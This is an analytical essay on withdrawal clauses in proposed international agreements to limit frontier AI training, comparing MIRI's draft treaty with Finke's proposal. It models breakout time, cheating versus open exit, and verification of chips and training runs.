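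Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the weaker Chinese account, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access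 to advanced chips, a move China opposed.

These announcements set no limits that a party could withdraw from, so none has an exit clause. The exit clauses discussed here come from researchers' proposals, which no government has adopted.

### Two proposed exit clauses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Inspectors would monitor training above 10^22. Each party would have to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead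 to superintelligence. The United States and China would at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

Article XV of the draft repeats the supreme-interests clause of the ABM and INF treaties but attaches much heavier conditions. A party must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems after it leaves. It must place its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment under control approved by the Executive Council, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

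The web version of the clause, *Article XV* from If Anyone Builds It, has the same conditions but uses a different name for the supervising body. MIRI's *Summary*, written after the draft, also gives 12 months. When the proposal appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still acknowledged in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

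Finke recommends four months' notice and does not require a state that leaves to surrender its chips. He imagines NATO's members and China limiting the computing power used in training, while a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. A threatened signatory would need to be free of the limit before the data centre was finished. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

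| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Large chip clusters | Handed over or disabled | Kept |
| Exposure after leaving | Protective Actions, including military force | No special terms |

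Finke's figure measures how long a signatory could safely wait before leaving, not how much warning its partners need. A threatened signatory wants a short notice period, while the partners it leaves behind want a long one. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this conflict. Its parties would respond to an outsider's dangerous programme with sanctions and, as a last resort, force, so they would not need to leave the treaty to match it.

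Finke would omit the exit clause if no one outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. In support, he cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the naval treaty let a party leave without giving a reason once a minimum term had passed, so it is better evidence for a fixed term before withdrawal than for having no exit at all. Finke's agreement would end after five years unless the parties extended it, so no signatory would be bound indefinitely even without an exit clause.

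The harsher terms in the MIRI draft may be hard to enforce against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The Executive Council makes decisions by consensus, and Article XV does not exclude a departing member from those decisions. Either state, while leaving, could therefore try to block every proposal for where its chips should go, although it would still have a duty to disable them. The draft's precedent for punishing a state after it leaves is the UN Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, but the United States and China can each veto such sanctions against themselves.

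### What a leaving state keeps

A missile programme needs a design, a factory and flight tests, and most of that work takes years. A state that leaves an AI agreement may already have everything it needs. Its chips will have run permitted AI systems until the day it leaves, its trained models will be in storage, and its researchers will remember their methods.

By a rough calculation, the breakout time could be short. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second in a common format for training, and a large training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At this rate, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and reach a hundred times that limit in a month. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about five years to reach the limit.

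Crossing a limit on computing power is easier than gaining a dangerous capability. Nobody knows how much training such a capability would take, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and a state that left the agreement might need time to prepare data, repeat failed runs and test the result. But if its data centres were intact, the state would probably need months, whereas the United States still had years of engineering to do when it left the ABM Treaty.

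Surrendering the chips would greatly lengthen the breakout time. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if existing chips and the chip supply chain were gone. Their draft leaves both in place for permitted uses, but a state that withdraws must hand over or disable them. The Executive Council can also require a party that breaks the treaty to give up its AI hardware. The draft relies on export controls to keep former parties from buying replacements.

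Partners would find it harder to take back trained models and methods. A government can copy a model file before inspectors arrive, and Article XV does not list such files among the assets a leaving state must give up. Some of these models could run on the small clusters the state may keep. Methods may matter even more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. The transformer architecture behind modern language models alone cut it to about a seventh. A state that had saved up such an improvement could do more with fewer chips. The draft's research ban is supposed to prevent a state from developing these improvements while it is a party.

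Partners get a warning equal to the notice period plus the breakout time. Finke's terms require four months' notice, so if a state needs one month for a forbidden training run, its partners have five months. MIRI's terms require a year's notice. If the state honours them, its partners have that year plus however long the state takes to replace its chips. If it gives notice and then refuses to surrender anything, its partners have 13 months, and the refusal also alerts them. Secret preparation before the notice would shorten the breakout time but not the notice period.

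Whether five months is enough depends on what partners want to do in that time. A partner that fears falling behind also needs to leave the limit. In an agreement with many parties, it remains bound until its own notice runs out, so a government that takes two months to respond will start two months late. It also matters whether the partner is ahead or behind. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China left on four months' notice and then needed seven months to catch up, the United States would keep its lead for 11 months. If the United States left, the gap could widen as soon as the four months ended. Notice therefore protects the leading country better, unless the limit has already closed the gap.

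A partner that fears superintelligence itself gains nothing by joining a race to build it. It needs time to persuade or pressure the leaving state to return, and four or five months is very little for that. The United States pressed Russia over the 9M729 missile for more than five years without success. For such a partner, MIRI's 12 months is the better choice, and the surrender of chips is worth more than any notice period.

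### A costly exit and the temptation to cheat

Terms that penalize leaving should persuade some states to stay, but they should also persuade some states that would have left openly to cheat instead. Suppose a state expects to gain V by developing AI free of the limit. If it leaves, it loses C under the exit terms, so it gains V − C. If it cheats, its partners have a probability p of catching it before it gains anything and imposing a penalty F, so its expected gain is V − p(V + F). The state therefore prefers leaving to cheating only when C is smaller than p(V + F).

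With invented values of 10 for both V and F, and a 20 per cent chance of early detection, the dividing line is an exit cost of 4. If exit terms cost a state 7, it would get 3 by withdrawing and an average of 6 by cheating. If the chance of early detection is 90 per cent, cheating brings an average loss of 8, so withdrawing is better even on the same exit terms. With these values of V and F, a state would also rather comply than cheat once the chance of early detection exceeds one half, because compliance brings 0 and cheating brings an average loss.

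MIRI's terms make C about as large as V. A state that has to give up its chips and chip factories to leave the treaty cannot then build frontier AI, so a government that wants to build it would be unlikely to use the clause as written. It could cheat secretly, or give notice and then refuse to hand anything over. Refusing would be an open breach, which partners should prefer to a secret one because they would have most of a year to respond. Scher and colleagues admit that consequences may fail to deter a determined state, as they failed with North Korea.

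Finke expects the opposite problem. He assumes that parties cannot shut down one another's AI systems and that mainly reputation holds them to the agreement, so he thinks a fairly small loss of sovereignty could push a signatory into a violation. That risk is a reason to keep exit easy, but if a state can easily leave with its chips intact, its former partners have little protection. Good verification eases this trade-off because partners can then impose heavier exit terms without driving states into secret programmes.

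### What inspectors could catch

Large training runs should be among the easier violations to detect. They need thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to report any run above 10^22 operations and submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and the supervising body could pause it halfway. Partners could then stop a breach before it produced anything.

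Chips outside the monitored facilities are more of a problem. Governments would first have to find these chips, and each would suspect the other of hiding some. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist yet, but think governments may build them as they come to see what is at stake. The later an agreement starts, the less its inspectors could trust that their count of chips was complete.

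Research is harder still to police, because a small team working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, auditors inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These measures would probably catch a careless programme. But the Soviet biological weapons programme, with thousands of staff, stayed hidden for well over a decade under a treaty without inspections, and an AI research team could be far smaller.

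A secret improvement in AI methods would also weaken the checks on chips. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, after three years it would be a twenty-seventh of what it was, and clusters that had been harmless would no longer be harmless.

A serious flaw in the draft is that either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, as long as they are the only members of the Executive Council. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council has approved the visit by consensus. Each country may still use its own satellites and spies, and has a right to all the information the supervising body collects. That would leave them better informed than the United States and Russia were in the last years of the INF Treaty, but they could end up in a similar argument over evidence that only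 one of them had seen.

### What each record predicts

We can also use the invented rates for stayers, leavers and cheats to forecast what a state will do in its next agreement. After an open exit, the state has about a 7 per cent chance of being a stayer, 71 per cent of being a leaver and 21 per cent of being a cheat. Over ten years, 2 per cent of stayers, 6 per cent of leavers and 80 per cent of cheats break the limit in secret. Multiplying each type's chance by its breach rate and adding the results gives a 22 per cent chance of a secret breach. The same method gives a 39 per cent chance that the state leaves.

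A state that has been caught in a secret breach has a 73 per cent chance of secretly breaching again and a 17 per cent chance of leaving, so its partners should mostly prepare for deception. The partners of a state that once left a treaty openly should mostly prepare for it to leave again.

To compare the two states, a partner has to estimate how much an exit and a secret breach would each harm it. Suppose an exit does 5 units of harm, on an arbitrary scale. If verification is weak, a secret breach might do 10, because the violator gains a lead while everyone else keeps to the limit. The expected harm is then 4.1 with the state that left and 8.2 with the state that cheated. If inspectors catch breaches early, a breach might do only 2. The expected harm is then 2.4 with the state that left and 2.3 with the state that cheated, so the two records are about equally worrying.

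A state with no known record would bring an expected loss of 4.1 under weak verification and 1.8 under early detection. A partner can therefore learn almost nothing useful from a past exit when verification is weak, because the extra risk of another exit cancels out the lower risk of a breach. When verification is strong, a past exit is a reason to prefer another state.

Which record is worse depends only on the ratio between the harm from a new breach and the harm from an exit. A past breach is the worse sign whenever a new breach would do more than about 43 per cent as much harm as an exit. This holds even if both harms are enormous, as they would be if either event could lead to uncontrolled superintelligence. If a breach did 10 units of harm, an exit would have to do more than 23 to reverse the ranking. Short notice and retained chips increase the harm from an exit, and early detection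 reduces the harm from a breach, so a past exit should count most under an agreement with Finke's terms and good inspections.

### How the forecasts change with the assumptions

The near tie under early detection assumes that states keep cheating while inspectors watch them, but some would probably stop. Suppose that 80 of every 100 states with a breach record would have broken the limit, and that inspections deter 60 of them. If all 60 leave the treaty instead, a state with the breach record has a 72 per cent chance of leaving, and its expected loss rises to 4.0, against 2.8 for the state that once left. If all 60 stay and comply, the expected losses are 1.2 and 2.1, so the state that once left has the higher loss. The state with the breach record has the higher loss once more than about 26 of the 60 leave.

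A state that has secretly violated a treaty might withdraw from the next one if good inspections make cheating difficult, so its partners also need strong exit terms. Russia has both violated treaties secretly and withdrawn from them openly, as it did with the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

Harsh exit terms change how leavers behave. In the original example, 50 leavers in 100 withdraw and 6 cheat. Suppose that harsh terms reduce withdrawals to 20, and that of the 30 leavers that no longer withdraw, 20 cheat and 10 comply. The table shows the results, with the harm an exit does to partners still set at 5.

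| Assumptions | Expected loss after a past open exit | Expected loss after a past detected breach |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verification | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| Early detection | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Early detection, deterred cheats leave | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Early detection, deterred cheats comply | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Weak verification, costly exit | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Early detection, costly exit | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Harsh exit terms do harm under weak verification and help under early detection. They do harm because some states that would have left cheat instead, which raises the loss to their partners from 5 to 10 each. But in these rows, a leaving state is assumed to keep its chips whatever the treaty requires. If it surrendered them, its partners might lose only 1 from an exit, and the expected loss after a past exit would fall to 3.8 under weak verification. Harsh terms would then be slightly better than easy ones even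 without good inspections. A partner should therefore ask whether the state would honour the exit terms, as well as whether it would leave.

In 2001 and 2002 the United States postponed missile defence tests and apparently kept the ABM Treaty's limits until the last day. But delaying tests for six months is a small sacrifice compared with handing over the country's largest data centres, most of which belong to private companies. In 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice of withdrawal, so a partner cannot assume that the United States would meet its obligations throughout a 12-month notice period if it believed another party had cheated.

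A shorter agreement reduces both risks. If the chance of each event is constant over time, a five-year term lowers the chance of an exit by a past leaver from 39 per cent to 23 per cent, and the chance of a breach by a past violator from 73 per cent to 50 per cent. The chance of a breach is still high because violators in the example start early. A shorter term is therefore more useful against a state that tends to leave than against one that tends to cheat.

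The expected loss also depends on the quality of the evidence. If partners wrongly accused five extra states in every 100 of each type, the expected loss after an alleged breach would fall from 8.2 to 7.1 under weak verification. This adjustment is appropriate for Russia, whose violation of the INF Treaty is very likely but not publicly proven. After a provoked exit like the American one from the INF Treaty, the expected loss would be 4.0 under weak verification and 1.9 under early detection, almost the same as for a state with no record. The American exit from the ABM Treaty lowers confidence in the United States more.

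An old record may no longer apply because the government has changed or because the state values AI differently from missiles. If a partner thought there was a 50% chance of this, its expected loss under weak verification would be 6.1 with a past violator and would stay at 4.1 with a past leaver. A past violation therefore remains the worse record when inspectors are unlikely to catch the next one, even if the partner discounts it heavily.

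### Which terms answer which record

China was never a party to the ABM or INF treaties, so neither record covers its conduct. An American negotiator who fears Chinese cheating would have to look at how China behaved in the treaties it did join. Russia's record would matter only if Russia signed, and Finke does not include it among the assumed signatories. For a bilateral agreement between the United States and China, the American record is the more relevant of the two, and it gives China more reason to worry about a lawful exit than about a secret breach. The United States' repeated withdrawals under Trump add to that worry about exit.

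China would worry most about an American exit under an agreement with short notice and no surrender of chips. An American exit would also hurt China more than an exit by most other states, because American developers lead the field. A longer notice period would help, but China would gain more from terms that keep the breakout time long, such as limits on preparing large training runs and a duty to disclose new data centres. It should also avoid irreversible sacrifices until the United States has made matching ones. Iran had already filled a reactor core with concrete when the United States left the nuclear deal, and a Chinese government that had destroyed its chips would be in the same position.

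Partners of a state with Russia's record need better inspections first. They would want a complete count of chips, permanent inspectors at large data centres, interviews with researchers and challenge inspections that the accused state cannot veto. They should also agree beforehand on how to settle factual disputes. Russia and the United States never arranged a test of the 9M729's range that both would accept. An AI agreement could specify which logs, code and chips a suspected state must produce, and how soon. Until such checks work, heavy penalties for leaving would be a mistake, because they would give that state another reason to hide what it is doing.

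Some technical measures could help against both withdrawal and covert violation. Scher and colleagues suggest switches inside chip clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's machines, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. Another option is to place the most important clusters in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. With any of these measures, partners would no longer depend on a departing state to surrender its chips. They would also have a remedy against a violator, at least for the chips they knew about. But a government that accepted a shutdown switch would have to trust its rival not to use it during an unrelated crisis, and if it doubted this, it would have a strong reason to keep some chips hidden.
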